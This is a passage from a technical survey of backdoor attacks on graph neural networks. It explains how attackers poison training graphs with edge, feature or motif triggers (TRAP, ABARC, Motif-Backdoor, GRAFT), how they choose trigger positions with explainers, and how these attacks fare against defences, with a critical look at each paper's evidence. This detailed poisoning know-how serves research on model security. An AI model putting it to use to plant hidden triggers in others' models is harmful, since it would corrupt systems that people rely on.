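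The attacker first trains a GCN on the dataset as the surrogate. They then pick graphs at random from the other classes and change their labels to the target label. The surrogate still tends to predict the true label for these graphs, so its loss on the new label is high. For each pair of nodes $u$ and $v$, the attacker calculates how this loss would respond to a small change in the corresponding entry $a_{uv}$ of the adjacency matrix. The result is a gradient, which they turn into a score:

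$$S(u,v) = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}}{\partial a_{uv}} \cdot (2a_{uv} - 1).$$

The second factor is 1 if the nodes have an edge and −1 if they do not. An existing edge with a gradient of 0.4 scores 0.4, and deleting it should lower the loss. A missing edge with a gradient of −0.7 scores 0.7, and adding it should lower the loss. The attacker changes the $M$ pairs with the highest scores, with $M = 5$ by default, and puts the altered graphs into the training data. They use the same procedure to attack a test graph.

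TRAP also has a two-level formulation, in which the attacker chooses edge changes using a surrogate model fitted to the training data. But in the paper's pseudocode, the attacker trains the surrogate once and keeps it fixed, whereas GTA repeatedly updates the trigger and the model in response to each other.

Yang and colleagues tested TRAP on Fingerprint, PROTEINS, WinMal and FRANKENSTEIN, a set of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations. Both TRAP and GTA used a GCN as the surrogate, and the victim then trained a new model on the poisoned data. The table gives the success rates for four victim architectures, in the order GCN, GAT, GIN, GraphSAGE.

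| Dataset | Fixed subgraph (%) | GTA (%) | TRAP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRANKENSTEIN | 84, 51, 92, 87 | 94, 90, 68, 95 | 96, 82, 98, 100 |
| Fingerprint | 30, 36, 39, 42 | 68, 69, 43, 66 | 72, 86, 76, 59 |
| PROTEINS | 33, 26, 47, 33 | 41, 53, 66, 55 | 78, 56, 69, 56 |
| WinMal | 49, 40, 60, 58 | 12, 46, 31, 16 | 76, 72, 61, 61 |

TRAP has the highest success rate in 14 of the 16 comparisons, and it never loses more than 2.4 percentage points of clean accuracy. Some of its leads are tiny. On PROTEINS, every TRAP success rate is a multiple of 1/45, which suggests a test on 45 graphs, so its lead of less than half a point over GTA on GraphSAGE is too small to be meaningful. On WinMal, TRAP leads GTA by 26 to 64 points.

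GTA does much worse in Yang and colleagues' experiments than in Dong and colleagues' rerun. With a GCN as the victim, its success rate on PROTEINS is 41%, compared with 100% in the rerun. Xi and colleagues designed GTA to train the model and the trigger generator together, but Yang and colleagues used it only to poison data, so their results show how well its triggers carry over to a model trained separately. The target class may also contribute to the difference, because Yang and colleagues targeted the smaller class in PROTEINS and Dong and colleagues targeted the larger one.

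Even under these conditions, GTA beats the fixed subgraph in 12 of 16 comparisons. This is better evidence for fitted triggers than Dong and colleagues' table, where both attacks score close to 100%. But on WinMal, which has the largest graphs, GTA loses to the fixed subgraph on three of the four architectures. A generator trained against one model can evidently produce triggers that another model fails to learn.

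Yang and colleagues also doubled the number of units in each layer of the victim's model without changing the surrogate. TRAP still had the highest success rate in 13 of 16 comparisons. They call TRAP the first transferable backdoor attack on GNNs, meaning that poisoned data prepared with one model can backdoor another. An attacker who uses a fixed subgraph needs this property less, since they do not use a model to design the trigger.

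The relative size of TRAP's changes, which its paper describes as small, depends on the input graph. Five edges are well under 1% of the edges in an average WinMal graph, 7% in PROTEINS, 28% in FRANKENSTEIN and 66% in Fingerprint, where the average graph has only 7.6 edges. On Fingerprint, changing one edge gave success rates of about 25% to 45%, and changing five gave 56% to 85%. Changing seven edges instead of five raised success rates little on Fingerprint or PROTEINS.

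### ABARC: changed features and untouched edges

For graph classification, Dong and colleagues' own attack, ABARC, alters node features rather than edges and scales the number of altered nodes to the graph's size. They argue that changed edges are easy to notice in a graph with a dozen nodes, and that a trigger of three or four nodes is too weak in a graph with hundreds.

The attacker picks a fixed share of each graph's nodes completely at random, 20% in the main experiments. For each feature, they calculate the average over the whole graph and add an offset. They then give the resulting value to all the trigger nodes, so these nodes end up with identical features. A greedy search makes the offsets as large as three constraints allow:

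- **Similarity:** if $X$ and $X'$ are the graph's features before and after the change, each strung together into one long vector, the cosine of the angle between them must exceed a threshold $T_G$.
- **Range:** a new value may not lie outside the range of values that the feature already has.
- **Type:** a feature that takes only whole numbers, such as an atomic number, must remain a whole number.

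In Dong and colleagues' worked example, a molecule has ten atoms, and each atom's features are its atomic number, its valence and two coordinates. The attacker picks two atoms. The average atomic number is 1.7, and the search raises it to 6, the atomic number of carbon. After the same process for the other features, both atoms have the values 6, 1, 15.6427 and 9.0303. The cosine between the old and new features is 0.7033, just above the example's threshold of 0.7.

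The altered molecule passes all three checks but is physically impossible, because two atoms now have the same coordinates. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that an atom's valence electrons should also match its bonds, but report that ABARC can't reach a high success rate if it has to follow this rule.

The similarity constraint is also loose. The main experiments use a cosine threshold of 0.5, which allows an angle of almost 60 degrees between feature vectors. The largest possible angle is 90 degrees when no feature is negative. Features with large values also dominate the cosine. In the example, the coordinates go up to 25 and the valence only to 1, so even a drastic change in valence would barely affect the cosine.

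With these settings, ABARC succeeded 97% to 99% of the time on AIDS, 96% to 100% on PROTEINS and 99% to 100% on Fingerprint. Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.64 percentage points. Its success rates are level with those of GTA and the fixed subgraph, so any advantage would have to be that it is harder to detect. Changing the share of trigger nodes between 10% and 50% made little difference. Raising the similarity threshold from 0.3 towards 0.99 reduced the success rate, so ABARC depends on being allowed to make large changes.

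For node classification, ABARC changes the attacked node's features. The attacker uses GNNExplainer, a method that scores how much each feature contributes to a prediction, to find the most important 30% of features, and sets them all to the same value. The attacker also removes some of the node's edges, because its neighbours would otherwise dilute the altered features. Dong and colleagues describe this step inconsistently. In their text, the attacker cuts edges to similar neighbours, but in their formula, pseudocode and worked example, the attacker cuts edges to dissimilar ones.

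They tested this version on two citation networks, Cora and CiteSeer, and on Flickr, a network of 89,250 images, with access to 5% of the data. Success rates ranged from 96% to 100%, and clean accuracy fell by at most 1.85 points. GTA's success rates on the same tasks ranged from 94% to 100%, so ABARC again roughly matches its competitors.

### What the model learns as the trigger

In Zhang and colleagues' fixed-subgraph attack, all the poisoned graphs contain the same trigger, which the model can learn. TRAP's poisoned graphs may have no edge change in common. They must still share something that clean graphs lack, or the model could not apply what it learned to new graphs.

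The six-node path from the worked example has ten pairs of nodes without an edge, so an attacker who adds five edges can choose them in 252 ways. With every feature set to 1 and a sum readout, the total after one round rises from 16 to 26 for all 252 choices. After two rounds the totals vary, but each is at least 114, compared with 44 for the original path. So a model can detect all of these triggers with one simple rule, even though they have no common pattern.

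A rule based on counting edges would be less reliable on real graphs, which already differ in their number of edges. It would also fail if TRAP adds edges in some graphs and deletes them in others. Yang and colleagues do not report how many of the changes were additions, so their models may have partly learned to count edges.

Yang and colleagues suggest that TRAP's poisoned graphs may work like adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. The edge changes push a graph's representation in the surrogate model towards the target class. Adversarial examples made for one model often fool others, and GNNs all pass messages in broadly similar ways, so the same changes might have a similar effect on the victim's model. They do not test this explanation.

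If they are right, a graph altered to look like the target class to the surrogate may also look like that class to a clean model. TRAP's success rates may then include ordinary adversarial attacks that need no backdoor. Yang and colleagues report no test of the altered graphs on clean models, which would have measured this. Zhang and colleagues did run such a test with their fixed subgraphs.

In their experiments on FRANKENSTEIN, raising the poisoning rate from 1% to 7% increased the success rate against a GCN from about 60% to 96%, so at least part of the effect is a backdoor. Against GIN, however, the success rate was already about 95% at a poisoning rate of 1%, and there is no figure for a rate of zero. The clean models are also weak on this dataset. GIN's accuracy is 62%, while always guessing the larger class would give 55%, so a clean model probably misclassifies many graphs even before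 anyone alters them.

GTA's triggers have a common element partly by design, because one generator produces them all and $\ell_{\text{atk}}$ pulls the embeddings of trigger-carrying graphs towards those of the target class. The shapes can differ as long as the model maps them to the same region. Dong and colleagues' edges-only test suggests that on molecules the model relies heavily on the generated features, because performance on AIDS fell by between 37 and 51 percentage points when the generator no longer controlled them.

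In ABARC's triggers, the altered nodes share identical features, usually with higher values than before. For the node-classification version, Dong and colleagues write that the model should recognise several features with the same value. But a GNN that adds or averages features can detect a general rise much more easily than a match between nodes scattered across a graph. The drop in success under a tighter similarity threshold is consistent with the model detecting the rise. Dong and colleagues did not run an experiment that raised each trigger node's features by a different amount, which would distinguish the two explanations.

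Zhang and colleagues had already used newly drawn random subgraphs as triggers, and these worked without a fixed shape. They did share a known size and density setting, whereas nobody has yet identified what TRAP's triggers have in common.

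## Motifs as triggers

GTA and TRAP compute a new trigger for each graph, which makes it hard to explain why one trigger works better than another. In *Motif-Backdoor*, Zheng, Xiong and colleagues (2022) return to a single fixed shape and study how the shape affects an attack on graph classification. They count how often each small pattern of edges occurs in the training data and use these counts to choose the trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to train a generator.

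### What counts as a motif

A motif is a small connection pattern that occurs in a type of graph more often than expected by chance. Triangles are a motif of friendship networks, for example, because two friends of the same person often know each other. Researchers identify motifs by comparing a pattern's count in the real graph with its counts in randomised graphs.

Zheng and colleagues give a definition of this kind but use the word for every connected pattern of three or four nodes. Their attack often prefers patterns that never occur in the data, which are not motifs under that definition. A more accurate term is graphlet, which means a small connected induced subgraph, whether common or rare. "Induced" means that the pattern includes every edge the graph has among the chosen nodes, so four nodes in a ring count as a ring only if no other edge connects them.

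Two connected patterns have three nodes, and six have four nodes. The table lists them with their counts in two of the paper's datasets. NCI1 contains 4,110 chemical compounds tested against cancer cells, and DBLP_v1 contains 19,456 small graphs of computer science publications. The DBLP_v1 columns give the average count of each pattern per graph in the target class.

| Label | Pattern | Edges | Occurs in NCI1 | DBLP_v1, all data | DBLP_v1, 5% sample |
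|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M31 | Three-node path | 2 | Yes | 49.84 | 52.17 |
| M32 | Triangle | 3 | No | 19.68 | 17.73 |
| M41 | Four-node path | 3 | Yes | 33.03 | 35.41 |
| M42 | Star with three arms | 3 | Yes | 185.08 | 185.76 |
| M43 | Ring of four | 4 | No | 0 | 0 |
| M44 | Triangle with a tail | 4 | No | 16.74 | 18.94 |
| M45 | Ring of four with one diagonal | 5 | No | 0 | 0 |
| M46 | Complete four-node pattern | 6 | No | 19.36 | 20.75 |

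Zheng and colleagues stop at four nodes because larger patterns take more time and memory to count, and because larger triggers tend to reduce clean accuracy more. The number of patterns also rises quickly, to 21 with five nodes and 112 with six.

One trigger can introduce several patterns that the original graph lacked. The six-node path from the worked example contains four three-node paths, three four-node paths and none of the other six patterns. Replacing the edges among its first four nodes with the complete four-node trigger leaves both path counts unchanged but adds four triangles, three triangles with a tail and one complete four-node pattern.

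### Pattern counts and attack success

Zheng and colleagues counted the eight patterns in PROTEINS, AIDS, NCI1 and DBLP_v1, separately for the target class and the other class. They then used each pattern in turn as the trigger, placed it at random positions and measured the attack's success rate against a GCN, a GIN and SAGPool.

Patterns that were rare or absent usually made better triggers than common ones. This was clearest on NCI1, where the five patterns that never occur all had higher success rates than the three that do, the two paths and the star.

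A likely reason is that a common pattern barely distinguishes poisoned graphs from clean ones. A chain of 30 atoms, about the size of an average NCI1 compound, already contains 28 three-node paths, so adding one more makes little difference to the model's input. Unpoisoned training compounds from both classes also contain such paths and keep their original labels, which weakens any association between the pattern and the target label. A pattern that occurs only in poisoned graphs has no such counterexamples in the training data.

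On NCI1, however, the absent patterns also add the most edges. Only about 7.5% of node pairs in an average NCI1 graph have an edge, so a few nodes picked at random usually have no edges between them. Inserting a triangle adds about 2.8 edges on average, and the other four absent patterns add between 3.6 and 5.6. The three patterns that do occur add at most 2.6. The NCI1 result would look the same if the model responded only to the number of added edges and not to rarity.

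A GNN also probably cannot recognise these patterns as shapes. If all nodes have the same features, a message-passing network cannot distinguish a ring of six nodes from a pair of separate triangles, because every node in both graphs has two neighbours and so gets the same vector in every round. Atom types and the edges around a trigger give a real model more information, but they don't give it a general ability to count triangles.

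On DBLP_v1, by contrast, the best trigger against a GCN was the four-node path, with a success rate of 67.46%, although this pattern is common there. It occurs an average of 33.03 times per graph in the target class and 9.34 times in the other class. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a pattern also makes a good trigger if it is more common in the target class than elsewhere. Such a trigger would push the model toward the target class, as the ordinary evidence for that class does.

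The number of edges cannot explain this result. DBLP_v1 graphs are small and dense, with an edge between about 40% of node pairs, so four random nodes have 2.4 edges between them on average. Replacing those edges with a four-node path adds less than one edge on average.

But the evidence for class bias comes mainly from this one dataset, and the four-node path isn't the only biased pattern. The classes differ even more in their number of three-node paths, by 41.52 per graph. Zheng and colleagues also don't test the altered graphs on a clean model, so some of the 67.46% may not come from the backdoor.

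### Three rules for choosing the trigger

From these observations, Zheng and colleagues derive three rules, in descending order of priority:

1. Choose a pattern that does not occur in the dataset.
2. Choose a pattern that is more common in the target class than in other classes.
3. Choose a pattern with more edges.

On NCI1, the absence rule leaves the triangle, the ring and the three denser four-node patterns. Their counts are all zero, so the class rule can't separate them, and the edge rule selects the complete four-node pattern. In a molecule, this is four atoms each bonded to the other three, a structure found in white phosphorus but almost never in drug-like compounds.

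On DBLP_v1, the ring and the ring with a diagonal never occur in the target class. If they are also missing from the other class, an attacker following the rules would choose the ring with a diagonal because it has more edges. The four-node path was the best trigger against a GCN, but an attacker following the highest-priority rule would not choose it.

The paper's main experiment includes a variant called Motif-R, in which the attacker chooses the pattern by the rules and places it at random. Against a GCN on DBLP_v1, Motif-R succeeded only 31.62% of the time, less than half the rate of the four-node path, which Zheng and colleagues had also placed at random, so the rules probably selected a different and worse pattern. With only eight candidates, an attacker could instead try each one on a surrogate model.

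The density of the graphs in DBLP_v1 is a more plausible cause of its lower success rates than the dataset's size. An average target-class graph there already contains about 20 triangles and 19 complete patterns, so another dense patch doesn't stand out. Zheng and colleagues attribute the lower rates to size, because clean training graphs greatly outnumber poisoned ones. But they poison 10% of the training graphs in every dataset, so the ratio is nine to one in all four and can't explain the difference.

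An attacker may see only part of the training data, so Zheng and colleagues repeated the counts on a random 5% of each dataset. On DBLP_v1, this sample has about 970 graphs. No count in the target class changed by more than about 13%, and the two patterns with a count of zero stayed at zero.

The smaller datasets are a harder test. In a 5% sample of NCI1 (about 205 compounds), the difference between the classes in three-node paths was 11.32 per graph, compared with 17.64 in the full data. The class rule needs only the direction of the difference, which was the same. The absence rule is more sensitive to sampling, because a rare pattern can easily be missing from a 5% sample of PROTEINS (56 graphs) and still occur in the rest.

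### Similar patterns activate each other's backdoors

In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues trained a GCN with one pattern as the trigger and tested it with each of the eight patterns. On the AIDS dataset, a model trained with triangles assigned the target label to 84.13% of the test graphs with a triangle and to 84.63% of those with a ring of four, which was not a trigger in training.

The paper attributes this to how a GNN combines vectors. In a triangle and in a ring of four, every node has exactly two neighbours within the pattern, so a model that averages over neighbours extracts the same features from both. This fits the ring-and-triangles example above. The paper sorts the patterns into three groups of interchangeable patterns: the paths and the star; the triangle and the ring; and the three remaining patterns, which all contain a triangle and a fourth node.

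A substitute trigger sometimes worked better than the one used in training. On PROTEINS, a model trained with a tailed triangle assigned the target label to 63.33% of the graphs carrying that motif and 71.75% of those carrying the complete motif, a difference of about 11 of the roughly 133 test graphs from the non-target class.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that the complete pattern works because it contains all the other patterns. A simpler explanation is that it affects the model in the same way as the tailed triangle, but more strongly, because it has two more edges among the same number of nodes. It may also damage the test graph more, which would mislead even a clean model.

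These groups may explain why the absence rule fails on DBLP_v1. The ring of four doesn't occur in the target class, but the triangle, which a GCN treats in much the same way, occurs about 20 times per graph. The ring with a diagonal is also absent, while the other two patterns in its group are common. On NCI1, every member of both groups is absent. An attacker who wants an unfamiliar trigger would therefore also have to count similar patterns.

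Zheng and colleagues use the same finding to explain why a defence that deletes suspicious edges did little against their attack, since a damaged trigger often turns into another pattern from its group.

### How much comes from shape and how much from position

The full Motif-Backdoor attack chooses the trigger's position as well as its shape, by looking for well-connected nodes that strongly affect a surrogate model's output. Comparing it with Motif-R shows how much choosing the position adds to the success rate. Both use triggers of at most four nodes and the same 10% poisoning rate. The table gives the success rates for GCN, SAGPool and GIN, in that order, each averaged over five runs.

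| Dataset | Random position, Motif-R (%) | Chosen position, full attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 71.92, 67.78, 70.30 | 88.59, 71.35, 89.08 |
| AIDS | 92.69, 65.42, 98.75 | 96.87, 65.89, 99.75 |
| NCI1 | 96.12, 88.01, 97.71 | 98.26, 97.63, 99.72 |
| DBLP_v1 | 31.62, 70.11, 70.74 | 64.57, 71.28, 72.78 |

Choosing the trigger's position instead of placing it at random raises the average success rate from about 77% to 85%, but most of this gain comes from a few cases. Against a GCN, the rate rises by 17 points on PROTEINS and by 33 on DBLP_v1. In eight of the twelve comparisons, it rises by less than five points. Some of these small gains could be due to chance. On DBLP_v1 with a GIN, for example, the gain is two points, while the standard deviation across runs is about 3.6. In other cases there was little room for improvement, as on AIDS with a GIN, where the random position already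 gave 98.75%.

The DBLP_v1 result with a GCN also shows that a good trigger shape can make up for random placement. The full attack reached 64.57% there, slightly less than the four-node path placed at random.

Shape appears to matter more than position overall. Zheng and colleagues tested random subgraphs in random positions as a baseline, which averaged about 56%. Choosing the shape by the rules added about 20 points, and choosing the position added another eight. Part of the gain from shape may again come from the number of edges. The random subgraphs had a density setting of 0.8, which gives a four-node trigger 4.8 edges on average, while the edge rule favours the complete pattern with six.

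SAGPool resisted the attack best on PROTEINS and AIDS. Zheng and colleagues suspect that its pooling sometimes discards the trigger's nodes. SAGPool gave no such protection against the 13-node random triggers on Twitter, perhaps because pooling is less likely to remove a larger trigger completely.

### Results from other groups

Two later papers reran the attack while studying other questions. In *Stealthy Yet Effective*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared rare motifs with the four-node path, which they chose because it is common and so should be harder to detect. They used four-node triggers, poisoned 5% of the training graphs and tested three architectures on each of four datasets. The rare motifs had the higher success rate in all twelve comparisons.

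On AIDS with a GCN, the rates were 92.69% for rare motifs and 56.08% for the path. The 92.69% figure matches Motif-R's result in Zheng and colleagues' paper to two decimal places, even though the two groups used different poisoning rates. Several other figures also match, so Wang and colleagues may have copied some results instead of rerunning the attacks.

Their results on FRANKENSTEIN don't have this problem, because Zheng and colleagues never used that dataset. Rare motifs succeeded 81% to 93% of the time there, and the four-node path 52% to 59%. This supports the absence rule on another set of molecules, though the number of edges may again play a part, since the path has only three. On ENZYMES, which has six classes, both kinds of motif failed, with success rates of 11% to 22%, close to the 17% expected from random guessing.

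Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested a defence against Motif-Backdoor in *Fine-tuning is Not Fine*. Before they applied the defence, the attack on a GIN succeeded 100% of the time on Fingerprint, 81.46% on COLLAB, 77.50% on AIDS and 42.68% on PROTEINS. Zheng and colleagues had reported 99.75% on AIDS and 89.08% on PROTEINS. Fingerprint's graphs are so small that a four-node pattern covers about half of one, which makes the 100% rate less impressive.

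Zhang, Sun and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training data, half the original rate, which accounts for some of the difference but probably not for a loss of 46 points on PROTEINS. When Zheng and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate in their own attack on a GIN with DBLP_v1, the success rate fell only from 72.78% to 64.01% at the lowest rate. The attack on PROTEINS therefore seems to depend on details of the implementation or the training procedure.

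### Graphlets in circuit designs

Most experiments on graph backdoors let the attacker change edges freely, even if the result is an impossible molecule, but an altered chip design must still work. In *GRAFT*, Kazemi Abharian and Pudukotai Dinakarrao (2026) apply motif triggers to graphs whose nodes are logic gates and whose edges are the signals between them. The trigger is redundant logic that adds a chosen graphlet to the graph without affecting the circuit's output. They ran the altered training circuits on 100,000 inputs and found no change in function.

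This requirement affects the choice of pattern. Like Zheng and colleagues, Kazemi Abharian and Pudukotai Dinakarrao first look for graphlets that never occur in the data. Among these, they prefer those with fewer edges, which are easier to fit into a circuit and less likely to attract attention in testing. They consider bias towards the target class last. If the circuits lacked the same five patterns as NCI1, these rules would select the triangle, whereas Motif-Backdoor's rules select the complete four-node pattern.

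The attack targets GNNs that do two security tasks. One GNN detects piracy by judging whether one circuit design is a copy of another. Its data consist of 2,701 pairs formed from 74 designs, all disguised versions of three small benchmark circuits. The attack succeeded close to 100% of the time with triggers sized at 10% to 20% of the circuit's nodes and poisoning rates of 5% to 15%. When the trigger was present, the model classified 17% to 25% of pairs correctly.

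The other model detects hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes hidden in a chip's design. The attack made it classify infected circuits as clean in 98% to 100% of cases. These percentages are based on very little data, since each of the three datasets has 29 circuits, with only five to eight in the test set. A poisoning rate of 5% amounts to about one training circuit. It would be surprising if a single example taught a model a reliable backdoor, so testing the trigger on clean models would be especially useful.

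The triggers are also so large that it is hard to attribute the attack's success to the graphlets. GRAFT considers graphlets of three to five nodes, but the smallest base circuit in the Trojan datasets has 668 nodes, so a trigger 10% of its size has about 67. Such a trigger must contain many copies of the graphlet or a lot of other logic. The experiments don't compare absent graphlets with common ones, so they don't test whether the absence rule holds for circuits.

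In *Graph Neural Networks for Hardware Vulnerability Analysis*, Alrahis and Sinanoglu (2023) described an earlier attack on the same three Trojan benchmarks that didn't use graphlet counts. Its trigger was also redundant logic, but the attacker controlled training, including that of a second model that recognises the trigger. The attack succeeded 80% to 87.5% of the time with triggers of 20% of the circuit's nodes, and 100% of the time with triggers of 50%. On test sets of five and eight circuits, 80% and 87.5% each correspond to a single failure, so GRAFT's apparent lead at the smaller trigger size may be a difference of one circuit per dataset.

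## Choosing the trigger's position with explanation methods

Most of the attacks described so far either place the trigger at random or, like GTA, search for the part of the graph most similar to the trigger. An attacker can instead use an explanation method, which scores how much each node, edge or feature contributed to a prediction. The attacker can then put the trigger on the parts that matter most to a clean model, or keep it away from them. Experiments have given conflicting results on which of these works better, and on whether either beats random placement.

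### How GNNExplainer and GraphLIME score an input

GNNExplainer takes a trained GNN and one of its predictions, then looks for a small part of the graph and a few features that are enough to reproduce that prediction. As Xu, Abad and Picek (2023), in *Rethinking the Trigger-injecting Position in Graph Backdoor Attack*, describe it, the method gives every edge and feature a "soft mask", a number that starts at a random value and then changes through training. The GNN's own weights stay fixed. In a common simplified form, the objective is

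$$\min_{M,\,m}\; -\log P_\Phi\big(\hat y \mid A \odot \sigma(M),\; X \odot \sigma(m)\big) + \text{penalties}.$$

Here $\hat y$ is the prediction to explain and $P_\Phi$ is the probability that the model gives it. $M$ contains one number per edge and $m$ one per feature. The function $\sigma$ maps each number to between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, so an edge with a mask value near 0 is almost removed from the graph. The penalties push down the mask values of edges and features that the prediction does not depend on.

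Suppose a model predicts with 90% probability that a molecule causes mutations. Masking out one bond lowers this to 40%, which raises the first term from 0.11 to 0.92. Masking out another bond instead lowers it only to 89%, which raises the term by 0.01. If keeping a bond adds a penalty of 0.05, GNNExplainer keeps the first bond and discards the other. To place a subgraph trigger, the attacker needs node scores, which can be computed by, for example, adding up the mask values of each node's edges.

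GraphLIME explains the prediction for a single node by ranking its features. It collects the nodes within a few hops and the model's predictions for them, then fits a simpler model to this neighbourhood with a technique called HSIC Lasso. For each feature $k$, a table $\bar K^{(k)}$ records how similar each pair of these nodes is in that feature. Another table, $\bar L$, records how similar the model's predictions for each pair are. GraphLIME then looks for weights $\beta_k$ that are never negative and make the feature tables add up to the prediction table as closely as possible:

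$$\min_{\beta \ge 0}\; \frac{1}{2}\Big\|\bar L - \sum_k \beta_k \bar K^{(k)}\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_k \beta_k.$$

The last term, with strength $\lambda$, drives most weights to exactly zero. The features with the largest weights are the explanation.

This makes GraphLIME much better at finding important features than at ranking unimportant ones. In Cora, each feature records whether a paper contains one of 1,433 words. Most of these words don't occur anywhere in a given paper's neighbourhood. They can't explain why predictions differ within that neighbourhood, so GraphLIME gives them all a weight of zero. An attacker looking for the 143 least important features therefore has to choose among hundreds with the same weight.

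### Random triggers in positions chosen by an explainer

Xu, Xue and Picek published the first attack of this kind in April 2021. For graph classification, the attacker uses the explainer only to choose the trigger's position. The trigger is a random Erdős-Rényi subgraph with a density setting of 0.8, as in Zhang, Jia and colleagues' attack. The attacker runs GNNExplainer on a clean model, ranks the nodes of each graph to be poisoned, and replaces the edges among the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked nodes with the trigger's edges. Xu, Xue and Picek use an explainer mainly because it is fast. Searching a graph for the subgraph most similar to a trigger, as GTA does, can take exponential time, whereas GNNExplainer needed 0.65 seconds per molecule.

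The experiments used Mutagenicity, a set of 4,337 molecules, and facebook_ct1, a set of 995 graphs of Facebook activity. Each trigger had 20% as many nodes as the average graph in its dataset, which is six or seven nodes for the molecules and about 20 for the Facebook graphs. The attacker poisoned 5% of the training graphs.

For node classification on Cora and CiteSeer, the attacker creates the trigger by setting 10% of a node's features to 1, choosing them with GraphLIME or at random. The table gives success rates, followed in brackets by the loss of clean accuracy in percentage points.

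| Dataset and model | Random (%) | Most important (%) | Least important (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity, GIN | 98.24 (2.80) | 93.66 (1.66) | 97.69 (2.65) |
| Mutagenicity, GraphSAGE | 79.73 (1.03) | 73.55 (0.58) | 82.24 (0.65) |
| facebook_ct1, GIN | 100 (3.93) | 95.35 (3.32) | 100 (0.52) |
| facebook_ct1, GraphSAGE | 64.23 (2.27) | 67.22 (2.64) | 69.57 (2.85) |
| Cora, GAT | 86.01 (2.23) | 84.11 (0.66) | 84.22 (1.95) |
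| CiteSeer, GAT | 96.35 (1.72) | 95.28 (1.39) | 96.26 (1.72) |

Choosing the trigger's position with the explainer was not clearly better than choosing it at random. The least important positions did better than random ones in two rows, worse in three and equally well in one. Both improvements were with GraphSAGE, and neither was large. On facebook_ct1, the test set has only about 166 graphs from the non-target class, so the difference of 5.3 points is about nine graphs. On Mutagenicity, the difference of 2.5 points is about 20 graphs out of 800.

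On Mutagenicity, triggers at the most important positions did worse than randomly placed ones, by 4.6 points on GIN and 6.2 on GraphSAGE. These gaps amount to about 37 and 49 graphs, too many to be explained by the choice of test graphs. Xu, Xue and Picek suggest that overwriting the most important subgraph makes the classes harder to tell apart, so the network uses capacity on separating them that it would otherwise use to learn the trigger. If so, clean accuracy should also fall, but on Mutagenicity the most important positions reduced it least.

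Random and least important positions should give similar results because random placement also leaves the important part of the graph almost untouched. In a molecule of 30 atoms, for example, a six-node trigger covers 15 pairs of atoms. If the attacker picks the atoms at random, on average only about 0.5 of these pairs lie entirely within the six most important atoms. On Cora and CiteSeer, the ties at the bottom of GraphLIME's ranking make the two strategies even more similar.

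Xu, Xue and Picek also recommend the least important positions because they expect a defender to have more trouble finding the trigger there. They argue that random placement is likely to hit a part of the graph that matters for the prediction, which would reveal the attack. The calculation for a 30-atom molecule suggests this risk is smaller than they assume. They didn't run a detector on any of the three placements.

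### Feature triggers and the recall score

In the 2023 follow-up, Xu, Abad and Picek investigated why the feature trigger's position matters in node classification. They used GNNExplainer instead of GraphLIME, halved the trigger to 5% of the features (about 72 in Cora) and poisoned 10% of the labelled training nodes instead of 15%. They repeated each experiment ten times.

Placing the trigger in the least important features gave a higher success rate than placing it in the most important ones in all four comparisons. For a GCN on Cora, the rates were 98.65% and 90.08%. In the other three comparisons, the gap was between 1.3 and 2.0 points, and every rate was above 97%. The standard deviations across runs were at most 0.3 points, so even the small gaps are probably real. Clean accuracy fell by less than one point throughout.

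These experiments have no random baseline, so they show that one end of the ranking works better than the other, but not that the explainer is useful. GNNExplainer may also have trouble ranking the least important features. A word that is absent from a paper and from those near it in the citation graph has the value 0, and multiplying 0 by a mask changes nothing, so the scores of such words differ only because of their random starting values and the penalties. The lowest-ranked features may therefore be effectively a random sample of the absent words.

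To explain the gap, Xu, Abad and Picek ran GNNExplainer a second time, now on the backdoored model and on test nodes that carried the trigger. For a trigger of $n$ features, they took the $n$ features that the backdoored model relied on most and counted how many belonged to the trigger:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{trigger features among the model's top } n}{n}.$$

A recall of 0.5 on Cora means that about 36 of the 72 trigger features are among the 72 features most important to the model. A random ranking would have a recall of about 0.05. Most test nodes scored above 0.5 under both strategies, and the nodes on which the attack succeeded generally scored much higher than those on which it failed. The least important positions produced fewer nodes with low scores, which Xu, Abad and Picek think is why those positions work better.

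The GCN on Cora was an exception, because failed attacks had recall scores as high as successful ones when the trigger was on the most important features. A high score is ambiguous under this strategy because the trigger occupies the features that a clean model uses to predict the node's true class. The backdoored model may rely on those features because it has learned the trigger or because it still associates them with the original class.

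Xu, Abad and Picek separated the two cases by doubling the length of the clean and backdoored models' feature lists. If the backdoored model responds only to the trigger, the features added to the two lists should have little in common, and recall should fall by half. This happened for the nodes where the attack succeeded. For the nodes where it failed, recall stayed high, which suggests that the backdoored model was still using the same features as the clean one. The backdoored model had also assigned all of these nodes to their original classes.

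The trigger's value may be part of the reason. The 2021 attack sets the trigger's features to 1, which adds those words to the Cora paper. If the follow-up kept this value, a trigger on the most important features adds words typical of the paper's own class, which strengthens the evidence the backdoor has to overcome. It also changes fewer features, because the paper already contains some of the words. A typical Cora paper contains about 18 of the 1,433 words, so adding 72 absent ones makes it very unusual, and a model could learn to react to their number alone. Setting the important features to 0 would instead remove evidence for the original class. Xu, Xue and Picek mention this option, but neither study reports results for it.

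The recall scores also weaken the argument that triggers in unimportant positions are hard to detect. A defender would run an explainer on the backdoored model, where features that were unimportant to the clean model become important.

### Motif-Backdoor and other evidence for important positions

Zheng and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about where to put a trigger. Motif-Backdoor ranks the nodes of each graph in two steps, without GNNExplainer. It first computes each node's degree centrality, which is its number of edges $d_i$ divided by the number it could have:

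$$DC_i = \frac{d_i}{N-1}.$$

The $k$ nodes with the highest values become candidates. The attacker then deletes each candidate $r$ in turn and measures how much the output of a surrogate model $F_\theta$ changes:

$$\text{subscore}_r = \big|F_\theta(G \text{ without } r) - F_\theta(G)\big|.$$

The attacker places the trigger on the candidates with the highest subscores. The surrogate is a two-layer GCN trained to reproduce the target model's confidence scores on the data the attacker has. Because of the absolute value, a node that supports the model's prediction can score as highly as one that counts against it. Deleting a well-connected node also deletes many edges, so both steps favour hubs.

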